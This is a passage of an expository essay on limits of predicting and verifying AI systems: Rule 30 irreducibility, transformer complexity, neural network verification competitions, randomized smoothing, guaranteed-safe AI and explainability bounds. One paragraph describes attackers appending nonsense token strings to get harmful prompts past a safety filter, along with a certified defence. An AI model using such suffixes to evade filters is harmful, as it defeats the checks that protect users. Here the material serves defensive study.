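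Shortcuts of this kind can also work for more complex starting rows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through a similar rule, Rule 102, in which each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right neighbour. When $T$ is a power of two, a cell after $T$ steps is the sum of just two cells of the starting row, because the others cancel. A program that uses this fact takes time proportional to $T$, while step-by-step simulation takes time proportional to $T^2$.

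The "or" in Rule 30 prevents this cancellation. Written as arithmetic, the rule is $l + c + r + cr$, keeping only whether the total is odd or even. As Wolfram points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, removing the product $cr$ would leave Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. With the product included, nobody has found a formula. The cells directly below the starting cell, known as the centre column, look like coin tosses:

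| Cells counted | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 52 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 481 | 519 |
| 10,000 | 5,032 | 4,968 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,768 | 499,232 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,025,038 | 499,974,962 |

In a billion tosses, a fair coin would land at least this far from an even split about one time in nine.

### The unsolved prize question

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th cell always takes at least on the order of $n$ steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a project working on the first question.

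The third question is Wolfram's test of irreducibility, but it sets a weaker condition than the informal idea suggests. Running Rule 30 as far as the $n$th cell takes about $n^2$ cell updates. If $n$ is one million, a proof that at least $n$ steps are necessary would still allow a method that takes a million steps instead of a trillion. Wolfram expects that some saving below $n^2$ is possible.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column of the pattern settles permanently on one colour. The proof does not rule out any other kind of repetition, such as black and white alternating forever. If the centre column did eventually repeat, its distant cells would be easy to find, so the answer to the third question would be no. But a no would not show that the column repeats, because some columns that never repeat have simple formulas.

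*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers one kind of shortcut, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the binary digits of $n$, starting with the least significant, and outputs the colour of the $n$th cell. Such a machine would need only about 30 steps for the billionth cell. The paper shows that any such machine that works for the whole column must have at least 8,191 states, but it does not rule out machines of that size or larger.

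Proving that no shortcut exists is much harder, because the proof must cover every possible program, including those that use mathematics nobody has invented yet. Lance Fortnow describes the same obstacle to proving P ≠ NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For Rule 30, Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds amount to little more than the time needed to read the digits of $n$.

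The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture, supported by decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut, including Wolfram's own attempts with statistical tests and neural networks. These failures are only moderate evidence that no shortcut exists. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the $n$th digit of π required all the earlier digits, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to compute a digit without them.

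### What would count as a shortcut

The informal definition of irreducibility must be revised before anyone could prove that a system is irreducible. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, so anyone can look up the 700-millionth without running the rule. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) observe in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the fastest program for any single result is one that prints it. Irreducibility therefore has to be a claim about one program that works for every $n$.

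It is also hard to define what it means to have no alternative to following the process. If irreducibility meant that every program must pass through exactly the same states, almost nothing would be irreducible, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and then correct the last one. This would avoid the original states without saving any work. Speed alone is not quite the right test either. Zwirn's example is $n!$, the product of the numbers from 1 to $n$. A program can multiply them in any order, so it need not compute $1!$, $2!$, $3!$ and so on along the way, even if it performs as many multiplications.

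Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility using machines that list $f(1), f(2), \ldots, f(n)$, where $f(n)$ is the state after $n$ steps. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) calls such a machine efficient if no other machine that lists these values is faster by more than a constant factor. The function $f$ is irreducible if every method of computing $f(n)$ must follow approximately the same path as an efficient machine. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that, if $f$ is irreducible, no method can compute $f(n)$ faster than the simulation itself.

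This definition works only for functions that have a fastest program, ignoring constant factors. Some artificial functions have none, because for every program that computes them there is a much faster one. Zwirn assumes that natural examples such as cellular automata do have a fastest program. One of Zwirn's candidates for an irreducible function adds up the first digit of $3^1$, the second digit of $3^2$ and so on, all in binary, and keeps one bit of the total. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 satisfies the definition. A proof would settle the third prize question.

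### What is proved about running time

The time hierarchy theorem, which does not depend on unproven assumptions, implies that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems are solvable in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that a universal machine, which can run any program it receives, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$.

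The reasoning resembles Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but it also limits the number of steps. Suppose a forecaster could work out what any program will have printed by step $t$, for any large $t$, in far fewer than $t$ steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the forecaster on its own code and prints something other than the forecast. The forecaster is fast enough that the program finishes before step $t$, so the forecast is wrong. Therefore, no forecaster can be both always right and much faster than every program it forecasts.

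Like the halting theorem, this theorem is about all programs together and does not identify any particular one as irreducible. Rule 90, for example, has a formula that predicts its behaviour very well. The program that makes the forecaster fail has to run the forecaster, which an ordinary cellular automaton or neural network does not do.

Rule 110 is universal, which means that a suitable starting row can make it carry out any computation. Universality alone does not guarantee speed, because a computation may run much more slowly inside the automaton than on an ordinary computer. In 2006, however, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown. They concluded that it is *P-complete* to predict what colour a given cell will be after $t$ steps from a given starting row, where the row and the number of steps both count towards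 the size of the problem. Every problem in P can therefore be translated into a prediction problem of this kind, and the translation is easy to do in parallel.

This theorem is proven outright, but the usual conclusion from it depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NC. NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve together in a number of steps that grows only like a power of $\log n$. If P ≠ NC, as most specialists believe, no parallel computer can predict Rule 110 that fast for every starting row. Even then, a method that reduced a million parallel steps to a thousand might exist, and particular starting rows might be easy. Recent progress has not removed the need for the conjecture. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof supplies no technique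 for separating the traditional classes.

### Predicting less than every cell

Someone who doesn't need every detail may be able to predict even a complicated automaton, such as Rule 146. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The patterns can look disorderly. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are black.

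Three adjacent cells can all be black only if five adjacent cells were black one step earlier. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. A block of three cells is therefore full after three steps exactly when that block and both its neighbours are full now. This is the rule of a simpler automaton, Rule 128. A run of full blocks loses one block from each end every three steps, so we can predict that a run of 100 will be gone after 150 steps without following the individual cells.

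The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such descriptions, which they call coarse-grainings, in papers published in 2004 and 2006. They found them for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110, even though it is universal. They found none for Rule 30, which Zwirn mentions as an automaton that seems impossible to coarse-grain. But they searched only small blocks, so their result does not prove that Rule 30 has no coarse-graining.

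This is good evidence that a system can have predictable features even when its details are unpredictable, but those features may not be useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any simplification that followed its own rule, and some of these discard nearly all the detail. For example, someone who wants to predict single cells in Rule 146 learns very little from knowing that no block is full.

### Wolfram's argument about trained networks

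In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram applies irreducibility to neural networks. He argues that training searches a huge variety of possible computations and keeps one that happens to give the right results, rather than building a structured mechanism. Irreducibility, he says, makes the available computations varied enough that the search rarely gets stuck, which is why training works. He also uses it to explain why trained networks are hard to understand. He expects there to be "pockets" of simple behaviour, but no general account of how a network works.

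The evidence comes from small models whose every step is visible. In one, each position in a grid uses either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and lasts exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switches the rule at one random position and keeps the change if the result is no worse. The program reaches the goal, usually through a complicated pattern in which Wolfram can find no mechanism. A person can design a simple solution by using Rule 146 at just one well-chosen position, but the program normally misses it. Similar grids learned to compute a simple mathematical function after about 50,000 random changes.

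These experiments show that a blind search can succeed without finding the solution a person would design, and the same may well be true of large networks. However, no step of the larger argument is a theorem. It is a conjecture that simple programs are irreducible, and another that this irreducibility helps training succeed. Wolfram concluded that there was no mechanism by looking at pictures, so he could have missed a less visible one. The argument extends from small grids to large networks by analogy, and large networks also train differently, through many small calculated adjustments to their weights.

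Another problem with the last step is that predicting a system quickly is different from explaining it. Rule 30 has a complete one-line description, but nobody can predict it quickly. A table of its first billion cells would predict those cells instantly without explaining them. An irreducible network might therefore have a good explanation that doesn't remove the need to run it. Other theorems address whether short explanations of networks exist and how hard they are to find. The claim is also difficult to test because Wolfram allows for pockets of simplicity, and any mechanism that researchers discover could count as one.

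### Sequential steps in a language model

Irreducibility is about long chains of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A single forward pass of a language model contains only a short chain. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a chain of 61 layers. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic, but most of it can happen at the same time.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which lies inside NC. Their proof covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If P ≠ NC, no transformer of this kind can predict Rule 110 in a single pass for every starting row and every number of steps. It has too few layers to simulate a long run step by step, and under the same assumption no general shortcut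 would fit in those layers.

Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this restriction. Each new token depends on those before it, so a 10,000-token answer from a 61-layer model can require up to 610,000 layers of computation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if they can write a polynomial number of tokens before answering. Such models can simulate Rule 110, so predicting all of them is at least as hard as predicting it.

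This result shows what is possible with suitably chosen weights. Nobody has proved that any deployed model's reasoning is irreducible, and a trained model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a question whose answer was obvious from the start. Even if a model's reasoning were proved irreducible, its behaviour could still be predicted by running a copy. Irreducibility matters when the forecast has to take less compute or time than running the model, as it might when a monitor has to check millions of conversations.

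### How often a cheap predictor guesses the next token

Speculative decoding, a common method of speeding up language models, gives a rough measure of how predictable their output is. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens. Because these tokens are already written down, the large model can check them all in one forward pass. At temperature zero, it accepts tokens up to the first one that differs from its own choice, replaces that one and discards the rest. The final text is the same as the large model would have produced alone.

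When tokens are drawn at random, a slightly more complicated test preserves the large model's probabilities. If the small model gives token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the large one gives it $p(x)$, the chance of accepting a guess is

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), q(x)\bigr)$$

This is 1 if the two models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never favour any of the same tokens. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, if $\alpha$ stays constant and the small model guesses $\gamma$ tokens at a time, each pass of the large model produces on average

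$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. For $\alpha = 0.85$ and four guesses, this is about 3.7.

Acceptance rates are high in practice. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (revised February 2025) gives a rate of 85% to 90%, across various topics, for an extra module that guesses one token beyond the next. Using the module made the model about 1.8 times as fast. *EAGLE-3* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of six to eight tokens per pass of the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna at temperature zero, with the highest average on programming problems. Much of what a language model writes, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing bracket in a line of code, is evidently easy to guess from what it has already written.

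However, these predictors have help that an outside observer would lack. DeepSeek's module and EAGLE-3 both read the large model's internal activity, so they work only while that model is running. The large model also corrects every mistake before the next round of predictions. If a predictor ran alone and each prediction had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right would be about 1 in 38,000, or about 1 in 11 million at 85%. Speculative decoding still requires the large model to process every token in the final text, but it saves time by processing several of them together.

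A small model can have a high acceptance rate and still fail to predict the large model's answer. The few rejected tokens may include the word "not" or the first step of a different proof, after which the two models would continue in different directions. Two models can also choose different words throughout and reach the same conclusion. Measuring how well a small model predicts a large one's conclusions therefore requires letting both finish and comparing their conclusions.

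## Checking a network on every possible input

Formal verification means proving that no allowed input makes a system break a stated rule. A verifier for neural networks takes the network's weights, a set of allowed inputs and a rule that the output should follow. It returns either a proof that the output follows the rule for every allowed input or a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the rule. If it finds neither in time, it returns "unknown". The bank could try all $2^{30}$ inputs to its small loan network, but most networks take inputs such as speeds or pixel brightnesses, which have far too many possible values to try.

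A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks that take in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and either advise a turn or report "clear of conflict". They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. They also argued that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete.

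### Turning a formula into a network

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", where each variable is either true (1) or false (0). The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

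A single ReLU is enough to compute this clause:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\bigl(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\bigr)$$

The clause is false only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. The ReLU then receives 1, so $y = 0$. In every other case, at least one of the three terms subtracted from 1 inside the ReLU equals 1, so the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and outputs zero, which makes $y = 1$.

For a formula with $m$ clauses, we build one such unit per clause and add up their outputs. The total is $m$ exactly when every clause is true. If a verifier proves that the total never reaches $m$, no choice of values satisfies the formula. If it finds a counterexample, that input is a satisfying choice. The network is about as large as the formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

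The difficulty is that network inputs can be fractions. If every input is ½, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1 and even an unsatisfiable formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a check on each input that was supposed to allow only values very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this check lets other values through, including ½. They replaced it with the requirement that

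$$\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

The two ReLUs together give the distance between $x$ and ½. That distance must be ½, so $x$ is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. The original proof used the violating input as the short evidence, but did not show that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Their proof instead uses a list of the active ReLUs, which are those that pass their input on unchanged. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a violating input if there is one.

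With these repairs, NP-completeness is proven unconditionally, but it rules out a fast general verifier only if P ≠ NP. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). If the number of ReLUs is capped at a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

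### What the theorem leaves open

Like most hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how hard it is to check a typical network or how long a particular trained one takes.

Current tools can fully check even some networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set of 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, encoded as ReLU networks. Trying every combination of 100 true-or-false values would take about $10^{30}$ forward passes. Four of the 13 competing tools settled all 100 cases, with time limits averaging under two minutes per case. These tools could still fail on larger or more carefully chosen formulas.

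Verifiers can also use rough bounds on a network's outputs instead of computing their exact range. For example, proving that an output never exceeds 8 also proves that it never exceeds 10, even if its true maximum is 3. Rough bounds are quick to compute, but they are sometimes too loose to prove a property that is true.

### Bounding and splitting

Suppose a network takes one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and uses two ReLUs to compute $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This is the absolute value of $x$, so it is never more than 1. We want a verifier to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

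The simplest method passes a range through each layer. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both units to output 1 at the same time, which never happens.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. These two cases prove the property. However, a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network.

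The other remedy is to use better bounds, such as straight lines that lie above each ReLU. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When we add these bounds, the $x$ terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1, so no splitting is needed. The best verifiers combine the two remedies. They compute linear bounds, split only where the bounds are inconclusive, and handle many cases at once on graphics processors.

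Katz and colleagues found that, in practice, their program never needed to split on most of the 300 ReLUs. The deepest chain of splits for any property averaged at most 69. The program was still slow, taking about 110 hours in total to check one property on 41 networks and running out of time on the other four. The 2026 competition included the same ten properties, making 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of under two minutes for each, though on more powerful hardware.

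### Results from the 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the groups were:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
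| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but in some of its cases only one pixel can vary. The transformers have only two or three layers, but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The success rates also depend on how people chose the cases. For the transformers and several other groups, the proposers removed images that a basic method could verify, so the percentages don't measure how often verification would succeed on an ordinary image.

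Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. In 60,000 attempts to determine whether small changes to an image could change its classification, each limited to 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 5%. Training a network this way makes it less accurate, however. One of the six sorts small photographs into ten categories and was trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. It classifies 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, and for 35% the verifier could also prove that no such change leads to a mistake. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly, but without such proofs.

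The verifiers contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool placed tenth overall claimed proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool claimed more than 123. The people who proposed these cases had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so this group is a weak test of whether claimed proofs are right. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

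Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. A proof might therefore fail for the network that actually runs if an output is extremely close to the limit.

### Small aviation networks with no remaining errors

If a network has few enough possible inputs, one can check them all and correct the errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbing or descending. In both, a large table already lists the correct advice for every situation on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The networks are meant to compress this table, which for the full system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, more than current aircraft computers have.

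The turning system consists of 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the climbing system of nine networks with about 4.05 million each. Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on all of these points, about 38.6 million in total, and compared the results with the table. The networks matched it on an average of 99.65% of points for turning and 97.77% for climbing. The mismatched points were stored in a small table of exceptions, which the system checks before it uses the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point. This would be true even if the networks were poor, but the table of exceptions would be larger. The turning system takes up 4.76 MiB and the climbing system 222.83 MiB.

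The guarantee covers only the grid points. A real aircraft will nearly always be between them, and the system then uses the advice for the nearest point. A 2021 version of the method used verifiers to prove agreement throughout continuous regions, but for a narrower range of situations. The 2026 prototypes are also simplified. In the turning system, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the turning system. A computer could still check that many, so exhaustive checking is practical here.

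### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for verifiers, by changing the system. Instead of classifying an image once, the new system adds random noise to it many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change for any image within a distance

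$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, then $R$ is about 0.64. The result holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that the network cannot treat the two groups very differently, whatever its weights are.

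The theorem is exact and unconditional, but the guarantee is probabilistic because we can only estimate $p$ from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. Unlike a test on sampled inputs, the guarantee covers every image within the distance $R$.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their system was correct and had a guaranteed distance of at least 0.5 for 49% of test images. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 pixel values, alters each one by about a third of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, so the guarantee covers only tiny changes. It also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so the original network may still be easy to fool.

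### From images to text

Language models are much harder to verify than image classifiers, partly because of their size and partly because of their inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier with only black-box access needs, in the worst case, roughly as many queries as there are allowed prompts, because the model might misbehave only on a prompt the verifier skipped. This limit is unconditional, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights. Such a verifier still needs a compact description of the allowed prompts.

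For images, "every pixel may change by at most two steps" is such a description. Text has no obvious equivalent. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP take as input 30 numbers that represent a sentence. Their designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all the corresponding points. The verifier then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. It found misclassified points in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but those points may not correspond to any actual sentence. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

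Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used synonyms in a similar way for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they checked components of individual layers. Such results can be combined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer falls within the region verified for the next. At the sixth layer, the region was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for parts of GPT-2's first two layers, using five samples of text. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many. These limits reflect current methods, because no theorem rules out verifying a particular language model.

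Some guarantees about text take surprisingly little computation. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed one for filters that detect harmful prompts. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful prompt past a filter by adding a string of nonsense to the end. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token endings, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. But the guarantee applies only to prompts that the filter flags as harmful without the nonsense.

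### Nobody can define "harmless" precisely

Each of these proofs needs a precisely defined property. For the aviation systems, the output must match a table, and for image classifiers, it must not change when the image changes slightly. Nobody knows how to define "this text is harmless" that precisely. Whether instructions for growing bacteria are harmful depends on which bacteria they are for, who will read them and what that reader already knows.

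Defining harm precisely is a separate problem from the difficulty of computation. Even if P were equal to NP and verifiers were instantaneous, someone would still have to specify what to prove, and a precise definition would not make large networks any easier to verify. The lack of an adequate definition is a gap in present knowledge, not a proven limit. It is hard to see how one could prove that no such definition exists, since the everyday notion of harm is itself imprecise.

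Even experts in a narrow field can specify the wrong property. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier correctly found violations in 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

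One substitute for a definition of harm is a second network that rates how harmful a text is. "No output scores above 0.5" is a precise property that one could in principle prove, but the proof would not rule out harmful text that the rating network scores at 0.5 or below. Some properties are precise without a rating network, such as that a text contains no entry from a list of passwords, or that a piece of code never writes outside a given folder. These are worth proving, though they cover only a small part of what people mean by harm.

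### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers nonetheless want to base AI safety on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose systems with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may prove that a violation is sufficiently improbable rather than impossible.

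Their approach has two good answers to the limits described so far. The first is that nobody has to verify an arbitrary network, as in the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build from proven parts. A powerful AI could design a simpler controller, or write a program, and supply a proof with it. The proof would be easy to check even if it was hard to find. NP-completeness is no obstacle, because it concerns verifying arbitrary networks.

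Second, a specification for one task doesn't have to define harm in general. In a power grid, for example, engineers know the limits on voltage and on the load each line can carry. VNN-COMP includes neural networks that plan the operation of power grids, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions about how far these networks might exceed such limits. A similar approach could work for much of the world's infrastructure. Writing the tools is also becoming easier. Two people had an AI write Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier in the competition, over two months.

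Critics reply that nobody can specify the most serious dangers. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. One could prove that a machine that makes DNA rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Proving that it will never make anything dangerous would require a model that predicts the effect of any new sequence on the human body, and biologists have no such model. The same applies to persuasion or fraud, where the model would have to predict how people will react to what they read.

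Proponents can answer that a specification may be stricter than necessary. If nobody can tell which new sequences are dangerous, the machine can be limited to those that people have already shown to be safe. This is a sound way to get a guarantee and works well for a device with one purpose. A general assistant limited to approved answers would lose most of its value, because people want it to answer questions that nobody anticipated.

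## Finding a short and faithful explanation of a network

Verification only works if someone states a property in advance. A good explanation of a network could be more useful, because people could use it to predict behaviour nobody had thought to ask about. An explanation is faithful if its predictions match what the network does. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody would learn much from reading it, so researchers want explanations that are also short.

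Getting a short and faithful explanation of a network depends on whether one exists, whether it is the only one, and whether anyone can find it in a reasonable time. The theorems about existence do not depend on unproven assumptions, but they rule out little. The results about search are more discouraging, though most rely on P ≠ NP or similar conjectures.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates the network's function $f$. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that, for some constant $c$,

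$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x.$$

The proof is that if $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation will be wrong about at least one input. Suppose a network reads a million bits and answers "no" to everything except one irregular string. Any exact description must include that string, so it needs about a million bits. The explanation "it always answers no" is only a few words long and is wrong about one input out of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. It is an excellent explanation for most purposes, but it would be dangerous if the string were a secret password that made the system do something harmful.

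Some functions have no good short explanation. One example is a function that gives a random yes or no to each of the $2^n$ inputs of $n$ bits. Rao states that, with high probability, any explanation of such a function is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless it is almost as long as the full table of answers. This claim is too strong, because an explanation that lists three quarters of the table and answers "no" to the rest is wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's proof still works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

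A trained network differs from a random table because it is already a very short description of its own behaviour. A table for the bank's loan network would take 134 megabytes, whereas a network with 10,000 weights fits in about 40 kilobytes.

Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In this argument, an explanation divides the space of inputs into small boxes and gives one answer per box, so 30 inputs with ten divisions each require $10^{30}$ boxes. But there are other ways to explain a function. For example, "add up the inputs" describes a smooth function exactly, however many inputs there are.

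A short and faithful description of a network may still be useless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network. A short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce the network exactly. But the program doesn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero prefers a particular move, and the only way to use it is to repeat the training.

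### What a complete explanation must contain

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that takes the AI's performance into account. They consider an explanation $e$ complete enough for a program to calculate the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that the AI gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Let $Y$ be the desired answer to a question $X$. Then, apart from small logarithmic terms,

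$$|e| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(Y \mid X)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[K(Y \mid X)\right]$$

Here $|e|$ is the explanation's length in bits, and $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the answer when given the question. The middle term is small if the AI performs well, i.e. gives the desired answers high probability.

The inequality comes from data compression. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and a standard code then needs about $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits to pick out an answer with probability $p$. The explanation and those bits together make a program that outputs the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

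An AI that performs well on a task with complex answers therefore cannot have a short, complete explanation. For instance, if a model correctly recalls a million phone numbers, a complete explanation of it has to contain those numbers.

The minimum length can be modest, though, because $K(Y \mid X)$ is never much more than the length of the answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is about 16,600 bits, or two kilobytes, so for answers of that length the inequality never requires more than about a page of explanation. Treating many questions as one long question can give a much higher minimum, as with the phone numbers. Nobody knows how high it is for a real language model, and no program can compute $K$ in general.

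Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This seems right, because someone investigating why a model gives bad medical advice doesn't need the phone numbers. Many systems could not satisfy a law that required short explanations with no errors, but neither paper proves that a trained network can't have a short explanation that is right 99.9% of the time.

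### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for the much stronger conclusion that no set of human-readable rules completely describes what a language model does. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules written by people. But expert systems turned out to be far weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that the abilities they lacked are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

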